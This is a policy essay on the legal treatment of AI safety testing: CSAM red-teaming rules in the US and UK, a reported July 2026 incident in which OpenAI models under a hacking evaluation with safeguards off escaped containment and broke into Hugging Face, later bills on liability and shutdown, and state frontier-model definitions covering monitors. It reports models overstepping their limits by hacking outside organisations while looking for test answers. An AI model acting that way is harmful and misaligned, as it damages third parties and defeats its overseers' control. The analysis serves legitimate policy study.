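### Why US law exposes testers of image models

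US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess sexual images of children, including computer-generated images that look like photographs of a real child. Wanting to make a model safer is not a defence. A tester who asks an image generator for such a picture to check its safeguards will have made an illegal image if the safeguards fail. The law provides a narrow defence for people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them, but it doesn't cover making them, and a serious test would need far more than two attempts.

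Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has made the best-known case for changing this. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes Stanford research that recommends Congress let companies test their models without fear of prosecution. In January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had it produce sexualised images of children, Pfefferkorn wrote in the New York Times that current laws don't "correctly distinguish" well-meaning testers from malicious users (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*).

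Prosecutors would probably have little interest in charging a well-known company's safety team, but the penalties are severe, and few company lawyers would let employees rely on a prosecutor's goodwill.

The Justice Department could reduce the risk with a policy like the one it issued in 2022 for security researchers. According to Newser, Pfefferkorn cites that policy as a warning about delay because it came only after major Russian hacks. Such a policy would still leave state prosecutors free to bring charges. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a safe harbour, and OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks state legislatures for one. OpenAI also wants the states to clarify when an attempt to create child abuse images is a crime. If they define attempts broadly, a tester could break the law even when the model refuses, so the clarification and the safe harbour need to go together.

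### The UK scheme for authorised testers

British developers had much the same problem. The Protection of Children Act 1978 protects people who can prove they had to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. But a developer checking an unreleased product can't be sure a court would consider testing it necessary. Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk".

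Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote that letter on 12 November 2025, the day the government announced its solution. Ministers would authorise particular organisations to test AI models, and those organisations would have a defence if they produced illegal material during testing. The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests for child abuse images. The amendments extended that power to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and text such as advice on grooming children, so it covers chatbots as well as image generators.

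The bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State create defences for people he or she has authorised to carry out "technology testing activities". Testing can have two purposes. One is to investigate whether someone built or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, as a charity might do with software from a criminal forum. The other is to check whether a technology could be used to create such material, which a developer would want to know before releasing a product.

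The Act does not specify who is eligible to test. Ministers have spoken of AI developers and child-safety organisations, and MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) names the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as a possible tester. The IWF is a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed. In the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, the Home Office adds that officials in any government department could be authorised, which would presumably allow AISI to take part.

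The Act leaves most of the conditions to later regulations or to the minister. It lets the minister suspend or withdraw an authorisation and charge fees to cover the scheme's running costs. Regulations can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Hanson promised the House of Lords "strict mandatory operational safeguards", as Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records, but gave no details. Obvious candidates would be rules on who may view the images, where testers store them and when they delete them.

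Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only lets ministers create the defence through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve in draft. Greenberg, reporting on the announcement, wrote prematurely that the government "has approved" charities and technology companies to run tests. Anyone who had started testing in reliance on that report would have had no new protection. It is unclear whether ministers have since made the regulations or authorised anyone.

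Section 111 also does not require a developer to test its models or to give an authorised tester access. It contains no new obligations and no power to inspect models, although MLex's summary describes both. One critic, quoted in Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, wanted "a mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision". Without such a duty, the scheme will help careful companies but have little effect on those that would rather not test their models.

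### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The government announced the scheme alongside new IWF figures, which appear in the first two rows of the table. The charity later published its figures for the whole of 2025 in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) and *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
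| AI-related items removed, January to October | 199 | 426 |
| Depictions of children aged two or under | 5 | 92 |
| AI videos, full year | 13 | 3,440 |
| AI images and videos together, full year | About 7,000 | 8,029 |

The first and last rows can't measure the same thing, because 426 items in ten months is far below 8,029 in a year. The IWF probably counted reports in the first row, and a single report can lead to a web page with many images. Depending on the row, the problem doubled in a year or grew by 14%.

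The last two rows also imply that still images fell from about 7,000 to 4,600, so the whole increase in 2025 came from video. The fall was brief, as IWF (2026) found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

These numbers are good evidence of a serious problem, but they don't measure how much pre-release testing would reduce it. The IWF counts only what its analysts find. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), offenders adapt off-the-shelf models, for example by training them on large collections of abuse images. A developer that finds a weakness can fix its next release, but can't recall copies that offenders have already downloaded and altered.

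### Named testers or a general defence

The Crime and Policing Act uses both approaches. Under section 111, only authorised testers can have a defence. Section 72 creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool built to create child abuse images, and gives a defence to anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. That defence covers possessing the tool but not the images it produces. Section 72 was not in force when section 111 took effect.

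A general defence is faster at first, because everyone can rely on it from the day it takes effect. The authorisation power came into force more than seven months after it was announced, and testers then had to wait for regulations and for approval. Once the regulations exist, though, the minister can add testers without going back to Parliament. The Home Office chose this design partly to avoid gaps in testing when the testers change.

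An authorised tester also knows before starting that the work is lawful, whereas someone relying on a general defence has to prove it after being charged with a highly stigmatising crime. Most companies would probably not take that risk, so a general defence could easily lead to fewer tests, even though it is the faster rule.

Named authorisation is also harder to abuse. A collector of child abuse images could claim to be a researcher, as APT31 did. Under a general defence, a court would have to decide whether to believe the claim, perhaps years later. With a list of authorised names, the police only need to check whether the collector's name is on it. An employee of an authorised organisation could still misuse the material, so the storage and access rules will matter.

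The list mainly disadvantages people who cannot get onto it. A small developer may not be able to afford the fees, and an academic who wants to check a company's claims may not persuade the Home Office that the work is necessary. For most kinds of red-teaming this would be a strong objection, since independent outsiders find faults that companies miss. It is weaker for child abuse images, because each additional tester means more illegal images and more people having to look at them. A few well-run organisations could probably do most of the useful testing, if at least some are independent of the developers.

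Biological testing also needs approval in advance, because a court can't take information back from a hostile government. But the expertise is spread across many countries, and a company may not know which specialist it needs until a test produces a strange result. Approving organisations and letting them choose their own screened testers, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, would make more sense, though the South African specialist would probably still have to wait for a licence.

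## The July 2026 OpenAI test that broke into Hugging Face

Biological and image tests are dangerous mainly because of what testers might do with the results, but in July 2026 a test itself harmed a company that had no part in it. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data.

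Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) says that they were looking for the answers to the test.

### The break-in and the two disclosures

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company blamed an autonomous AI agent system but did not know whose it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and publicly admitted causing the attack on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

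Hugging Face found that the attacker had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the keys and passwords its services use. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's later technical report described greater damage. OpenAI's agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of connected machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials, and it reported the attack to the police.

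### Why the safeguards were off

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real flaws in popular software such as the Linux kernel. In each task, a model must turn a reported flaw into a working attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, notes that academics built the test with feedback from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their published results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 157 times.

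OpenAI's public products have classifiers that stop a model from doing high-risk hacking. OpenAI wanted to know what the model could do without them, and a low score with the classifiers on might mean only that they had blocked the model. What a model can do without safeguards matters because users sometimes find ways around them and thieves may steal a model outright. A developer also needs to know those abilities to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

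Banning such tests would therefore be a mistake. But a model is most likely to do damage during them, because it is new, its safeguards are off, and it has been told to attack something. The model behind most of the July activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a rule that applies on release would not have covered it. The voluntary federal process has the same gap, since officials see a model shortly before its release. (According to IAPP, the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the testing framework.) If lawmakers exempt testing from the duties that apply on release and don't replace them, they leave the riskiest stage uncovered.

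A developer could probably make these tests safer without spoiling them. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the July activity as unsafe. Using them to block the model would have ruined the measurement, but they could have alerted staff instead.

A duty to monitor would have added little here without a rule about when to stop. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity from an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert, on 5 July, led OpenAI to take a compromised service offline and add protections. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and the events that led to the break-in began the next day.

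### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

To investigate the attack, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading models that run on their developers' servers. It had to send them large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

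Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer is the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left its network.

So the models doing the damage ran without safeguards, while the models that might have helped contain it still had them. Willison calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts security. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open-weight models because it hosts them, but it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

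That advice suits companies with spare hardware and people who can run a large model, but a small firm may have neither. OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders more help from its models. Like any exemption for authorised users, the programme requires approval in advance, and a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait for that. Developers could reduce the problem by approving the specialist firms that companies hire after an attack, because each firm serves many clients.

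Loosening the safeguards for everyone would be riskier, because an attacker could pose as a defender, as APT31 did, paste in the same log, and ask which parts of the attack worked.

### Proving that somebody meant to break in

Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors bringing a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) must be ready to prove that defendants knew, when they acted, the facts that made the access unauthorised. A person who did what the models did, or a criminal who sent a program to do it, would almost certainly face charges. But nobody at OpenAI had asked for the break-in, and apparently nobody there knew about it until it was over.

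Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that this result was hard to defend. He said that any of the long reports on the incident would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

The comparison explains why people find the outcome unfair, but it doesn't supply the missing proof. A court can sometimes hold an employer responsible for an employee's intentions, but no court has yet treated an AI agent as having intentions of that kind. Ohm seems to accept this. Ohm also told the senators that current law has trouble with hacking that no human intended, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The comparison works better as an argument for changing the law.

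Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not bring a CFAA charge "as the statute exists today". Bailey also doubts an amendment would help much, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology. Bailey has no obvious reason to favour AI companies, but helped write the department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers.

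Some lawyers think the Act's provision on reckless damage could offer a way round the problem. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could be reckless if it disables safeguards on a model built to exploit flaws and leaves it some connection to outside networks. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld a conviction over a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers without further direction from its author.

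This theory is weaker than it looks, because recklessness is enough only for the damage. The provision still requires that the person "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization." Unlike Morris, who meant the program to enter other people's computers, OpenAI meant to keep its models inside its own.

President Trump's order of 2 June told the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but an order can't remove an element of the offence. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no criminal charges had followed by 13 October, though California's Attorney General had opened an inquiry.

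The courts have said little so far. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that on 5 August an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to win a CFAA claim against Perplexity, whose AI agents had covertly entered Amazon customers' accounts. Those agents were working for human users, so the ruling doesn't settle how the law treats an agent that acts without anyone's instructions.

### When repeated accidents become knowledge

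Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, thinks that the first company whose models broke out could say it hadn't known they were capable of it, but that no company can use that defence after a second, third or fourth case.

Anthropic disclosed a similar case about a week after OpenAI's announcement, according to Cohen and colleagues. It had reviewed the records of its own hacking evaluations and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, two of which had not noticed. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) mentions a similar disclosure by Meta and a September report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. Mills reports that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government health website.

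Kajunju's argument is much stronger for a test started now than for the Google and Anthropic incidents. Google's test took place before the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic found its cases by looking back through old records, so these companies could not have learned from an incident that had not yet happened or that nobody had disclosed.

OpenAI's own earlier warnings are better evidence for judging it in July than other companies' accidents. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, and the two alerts followed. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation, called the decision to keep testing reckless, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI says in its technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the early activity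 meant. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

Even so, knowing that a test is badly contained is a good basis for a claim of carelessness, but the CFAA's main offence requires something closer to knowing that the test has entered a particular company's computers.

A rule that depends on what a company knew can also discourage it from finding out. Anthropic discovered its three cases because it looked for them, and two of the victims might otherwise never have heard of them. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved it. Such a record can help to rebut a charge of recklessness, but it would help the prosecutor if it showed that the company had ignored warnings.

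### The California lawsuit

A civil case may produce the first ruling. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court under California's computer crime law. LASST wants an order against further break-ins, reports Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

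LASST relies on a California law in force since January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This doesn't prove the rest of LASST's case, because the computer crime law still covers only someone who "knowingly" and without permission gains or causes access. The ban also concerns harm "to the plaintiff", which could be a problem for LASST because the agents broke into Hugging Face rather than LASST.

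Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a broader dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. There is a good case for applying the stricter rule to tests like ExploitGym, because the developer chooses when to run the test and how to contain it, while the victim doesn't know it is happening. Courts have long applied a similar rule to blasting with explosives. But a university team might stop testing because, unlike OpenAI, it couldn't afford to pay for one accident. Insurance or a cap on damages for small testers might deal with that.

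At a House hearing on 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed any liability exemption for the leading AI companies. Uren agrees and regards the break-ins as foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented.

### The shutdown bill's exclusion for testing

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous AI system to be slowed or shut down. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and report serious incidents within 15 days. Defying an emergency order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day.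 Companies given an order could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours or go to a federal appeals court, but asking the department would not suspend the order.

The department could issue an order only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Others are interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have fitted the last description, but the bill counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

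Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that an identical break-in would therefore not appear to trigger the new power, although the sponsors had cited the incident as a reason for the bill. The drafters were probably thinking of tests that stay in the laboratory, since the draft is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI took responsibility.

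The exclusion makes sense for those tests. Suppose a red team puts a model in a sealed environment and tries to make it resist being switched off. If the model resists, the test has succeeded, and treating the result as a national emergency would discourage further testing. This reason no longer applies once a test damages an outsider's computers.

A lawyer might argue that the exclusion already ends at that point, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define, and ExploitGym was structured. Congress could fix this by limiting the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

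### Duties on people who run dangerous tests

OpenAI itself promised tighter network controls for its research systems, regular security testing, better monitoring and a more centralised response to incidents. It accepted that some controls would slow its research. It also invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what the models had done. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI can relax them when competition makes the delay harder to accept.

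Members of Congress have pressed for more information. The Office of Congressman Casar complained that OpenAI had not released its logs and that the company's answers revealed "improper sandboxing", meaning the test was poorly isolated. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

Several bills go further, though few deal directly with test environments. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. As 葉 describes their AI Agent Accountability Act, a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. A company running ExploitGym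 could hardly deny knowing that, since the test measures hacking ability. A company also couldn't protect itself by not testing, because the bill covers developers who should have known.

| Law or proposal | What it requires or punishes | Would it cover a repeat of the July test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without authorisation | Doubtful, unless somebody knew of the access |
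| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut down, incident reports, obedience to emergency orders | Probably not, because of the exclusion for testing |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by agents without reasonable safeguards | Probably |
| House bill on security audits | Independent audits of the most powerful models | Only if auditors examine the test environment |
| House bill on agent standards | Federal security standards, voluntary for most organisations | Only if the tester adopts them |

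The bill on audits came from six House members of both parties, and the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to a news report republished by the Office of Congressman Lieu. The bill on standards would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write them. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to comply. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills by early December 2026, and those still pending will lapse when the new Congress begins in January.

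Liability and audits would give developers a reason to contain their tests, but not a method for doing it. A direct duty could require independent monitoring that stays on when other safeguards are off, a named person with the authority to stop the test, and a prompt warning to any outsider the test reaches. The warning would have mattered most to the two organisations that learned of their break-ins from Anthropic, and less to Hugging Face, which caught the attack itself.

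Such a duty should cover only evaluations in which the model is good at hacking, can run programs and has some path to an outside network, however narrow. It should not cover AVISE, for instance, which tests chatbots, because a chatbot that can only write text can't break into anything. When an evaluation meets those conditions, the duty should apply to a university team running ExploitGym on a strong model as well as to OpenAI, because the model is no easier to contain when the team is small or academic.

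## Dual-use and frontier-model definitions in US AI law

A duty to contain tests like ExploitGym would apply only to models that are good at hacking, so someone would have to decide which models qualify. US lawmakers have mostly avoided judging models one at a time. A 2023 executive order described dangerous abilities but based its reporting requirement on training compute. The state laws that followed rely on training compute and the developer's revenue. None of these rules depends on whether a model does oversight work, and in practice they cover very few oversight tools, mainly those that a large developer builds from its own best models.

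### The "dual-use foundation model" of 2023

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on broad data, is useful in many contexts and has "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers a model learns in training. The model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

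The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and evading human control through deception.

Despite the name, a model's good uses did not offset its bad ones under the definition. A model that companies used only to find flaws in their own code could still have met it, because attackers need the same skill. Models also counted "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards", so adding a good monitor did not exempt a model. Claude Fable 5, with its classifiers, would have been in the same category as Mythos 5.

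The order told the Commerce Secretary to make companies report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their red-teaming results. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

That lower threshold could have applied to an oversight tool. The same executive order encouraged companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences. A company that trained a large screening model mostly on DNA might have passed 10^23 operations and had to report the model, even though its whole purpose was to stop people from making weapons. The threshold had no exception for such models.

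President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the binding definitions now come from the states. The voluntary process of June 2026, which applies to "covered frontier models", revives part of the order's approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the process as treating advanced AI systems as "potential dual-use tools".

### Which models and developers the states cover

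The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "foundation model" as a model trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many different tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer", and a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

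Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model faces none for ignoring its duties.

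New York and Illinois copied most of this. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten text is in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

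| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

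None of the three laws classifies a model by whether people use it for oversight. They mention testing and oversight in several places, nearly always in connection with the frontier model being tested.

A developer does not "deploy" a model in California or New York by giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate that model. Illinois also excludes access given mainly for "researching" the model. Anthropic therefore does not yet have to publish a release report if it lends an unreleased model to AISI for testing. But a developer that sells a frontier model to banks to monitor their chatbots is deploying it, because the banks are using the model to check something else.

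The laws also count some deception by a model as a critical safety incident, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. This exception protects the kind of laboratory test that the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for "structured testing" was probably meant to cover, but its wording is much narrower.

New York's law has one exemption that could help people who build oversight tools. It covers accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, whether they are building a monitor or a more powerful chatbot.

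### The training compute of a small monitor

Most monitors fall outside these laws because they are small. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each training token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model uses about two of these operations, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

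Take a monitor with 8 billion parameters that a company trains from scratch on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

That is roughly 1/140 of the threshold. With the same training data, the monitor would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26. The estimate is rough, but even if it were off by a factor of two, the monitor would still be far below the threshold.

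Many oversight tools involve no training. PyRIT and AVISE, for example, test models that are already trained. Companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms. This holds even if the underlying model is far above the threshold.

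The makers of these tools are exempt because of their size. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a company selling monitors is usually one of those. This seems reasonable for laws about catastrophes, but training compute is a poor guide to the harm that an oversight tool can do. An 8-billion-parameter monitor trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations might scan the private conversations of a million people, or miss a quarter of the attacks it was bought to catch.

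### Monitors adapted from a frontier model

The result changes if a large developer builds a monitor from its own frontier model. Suppose it trained the original with 3 × 10^26 operations, then used another 3 × 10^21 to fine-tune a copy (train it further) on conversations that staff had labelled safe or unsafe. The fine-tuning is only a hundred-thousandth of the total, but the state laws count the original training as well as later changes, so the monitor's total is still three times the threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also notes that SB 53 counts both.

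Two monitors could therefore do the same job with the same error rate, and only one would be covered. Covering only the adapted monitor is defensible because it probably keeps much of the original model's knowledge, and a thief might be able to train it back into a general model. The 8-billion-parameter monitor was never a frontier model, so nobody could recover one from it.

The developer could argue that its monitor is no longer a foundation model, because a program that answers only "allow" or "block" isn't "designed for generality of output", even if the original model was. But the underlying model may still be easy to adapt to other tasks. The laws don't specify whether to judge the design of the original model or of the finished monitor, and I would not expect a cautious company to assume that only the finished monitor counts.

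If the adapted monitor counts as a frontier model, selling it to customers would require a release report. Internal use would not, but a large developer's framework must still address that use, including the risk of a frontier model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". That risk is real for a monitor built from the model it monitors, since the two may share the same blind spots.

A developer could probably avoid the question through distillation, by training a small model on the frontier model's classifications of millions of conversations. The laws count the computing used for changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", but the small model is a new one. They don't mention the computing used to produce its training data.

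In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, so a small company that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model with 3 × 10^21 operations falls outside the definition. Illinois's text is less clear. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original training run. The natural reading is still that the company must have done the large-scale training itself.

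### Michigan's wording on evaluation

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), which Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, comes closer to recognising oversight work. It attracted support from both parties, but a few weeks after its introduction Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported that it was in trouble, and it had not become law by August 2026.

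Under the bill, "deploy" includes a developer's own use of a model, except use that is reasonably necessary for "evaluating the foundation model or other foundation models". The words "or other foundation models" would extend the exception to a model that attacks other models in a red-team exercise, or one that scores their answers, as the judging model in AVISE does. It is less clear that the exception would cover a monitor, which watches a system that real customers are using. A developer could call monitoring continuous evaluation, though most people would call it operation.

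The practical benefit would be fairly small because the bill also covers risks from developing and storing a model. A developer would still have to consider whether its red-teaming model could do serious damage if somebody stole it.

Michigan sets its threshold in dollars instead of operations. A "large developer" must have used at least $5 million of computing on one foundation model, and at least $100 million on one or more models within the past 12 months. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, the 8-billion-parameter monitor takes 500,000 chip-hours to train, at a cost of $1.25 million. That is a quarter of the $5 million minimum, but a company that trained nothing else would be far below the $100 million minimum.

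Once a developer passes both tests, its safety protocol covers its foundation models of every size. The protocol must explain how the developer excludes models that pose only a "limited critical risk". A large developer could use this exclusion for a small, harmless monitor, but not for a red-teaming model that can break into hospitals. Risk seems a better basis for lighter treatment than a model's purpose. The weakness is that the developer judges the risk itself, although the bill would require outside audits of whether it followed its own protocol.

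### Three descriptions of a cyberattack

The state texts also differ on the hacking risks developers should consider, and this could affect testers more than the thresholds do. Michigan's bill lists "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". California's law covers a frontier model that carries out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and New York and Illinois use the same words. None of the four texts defines "cyberattack".

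The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines a cyberattack as both getting into a computer or network "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. It also keeps California's condition about human oversight.

Suppose a bank hires a security firm to test its payment servers. The firm runs an AI agent overnight, and the agent finds a flaw, uses it to get into a server, and writes a report. The contract allows all of this, and nobody approves the individual steps.

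Under Michigan's wording, a model has clearly assisted, so the remaining question is whether a break-in with the owner's permission counts as a "cyberattack". In ordinary speech it probably doesn't, but the bill doesn't explicitly exclude it. The same question would arise if a human tester used a model only to sort the results of a scan.

California's wording excludes the human tester from the definition, but it is unclear whether it also excludes the agent that ran overnight. The firm chose the target and could have stopped the test, which may be enough to count as "meaningful" supervision, but may not be if everyone was asleep.

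Under Connecticut's wording, the test is clearly not a cyberattack, because the bank gave permission. The wording also works well when a test goes wrong. If the agent moves from the bank's server to a supplier's and crashes it, the event is a cyberattack because the agent has caused damage without permission. Much the same distinction would apply to OpenAI's July test, in which attacks inside the test environment were authorised but attacks on Hugging Face were not.

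The table sets aside the requirement of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, which none of these cases would normally meet.

| Case | Michigan bill | California | Connecticut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human tester with permission uses a model to sort scan results | Unclear | Outside | Outside |
| Agent tests a bank overnight with permission | Unclear | Unclear | Outside |
| Unsupervised agent strays and crashes a supplier's server | Covered | Covered | Covered |
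| Unsupervised agent copies a stranger's data but changes nothing | Probably covered | Probably covered | Not a cyberattack, though perhaps theft |
| Criminal directs a model step by step to shut down a hospital | Covered | Probably outside | Probably outside |

The last row shows the purpose of Michigan's broad wording. A criminal who directs every step is, in a sense, supervising the AI, so California's definition seems to exclude an attack that many people would consider the obvious danger. APT31's operators directed Gemini in this way. A better definition might combine Michigan's "assisted by" with Connecticut's reference to authorisation, and drop the oversight condition. It would cover the criminal and the straying agent but exclude both authorised tests.

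Connecticut's definition also has a limited effect. It appears in the part of the Act that protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) describes that part the same way. That part doesn't require developers to plan for such risks. For now, the law with the best wording has the weakest connection to which tasks models will perform.

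### Whether compliance filters burden researchers

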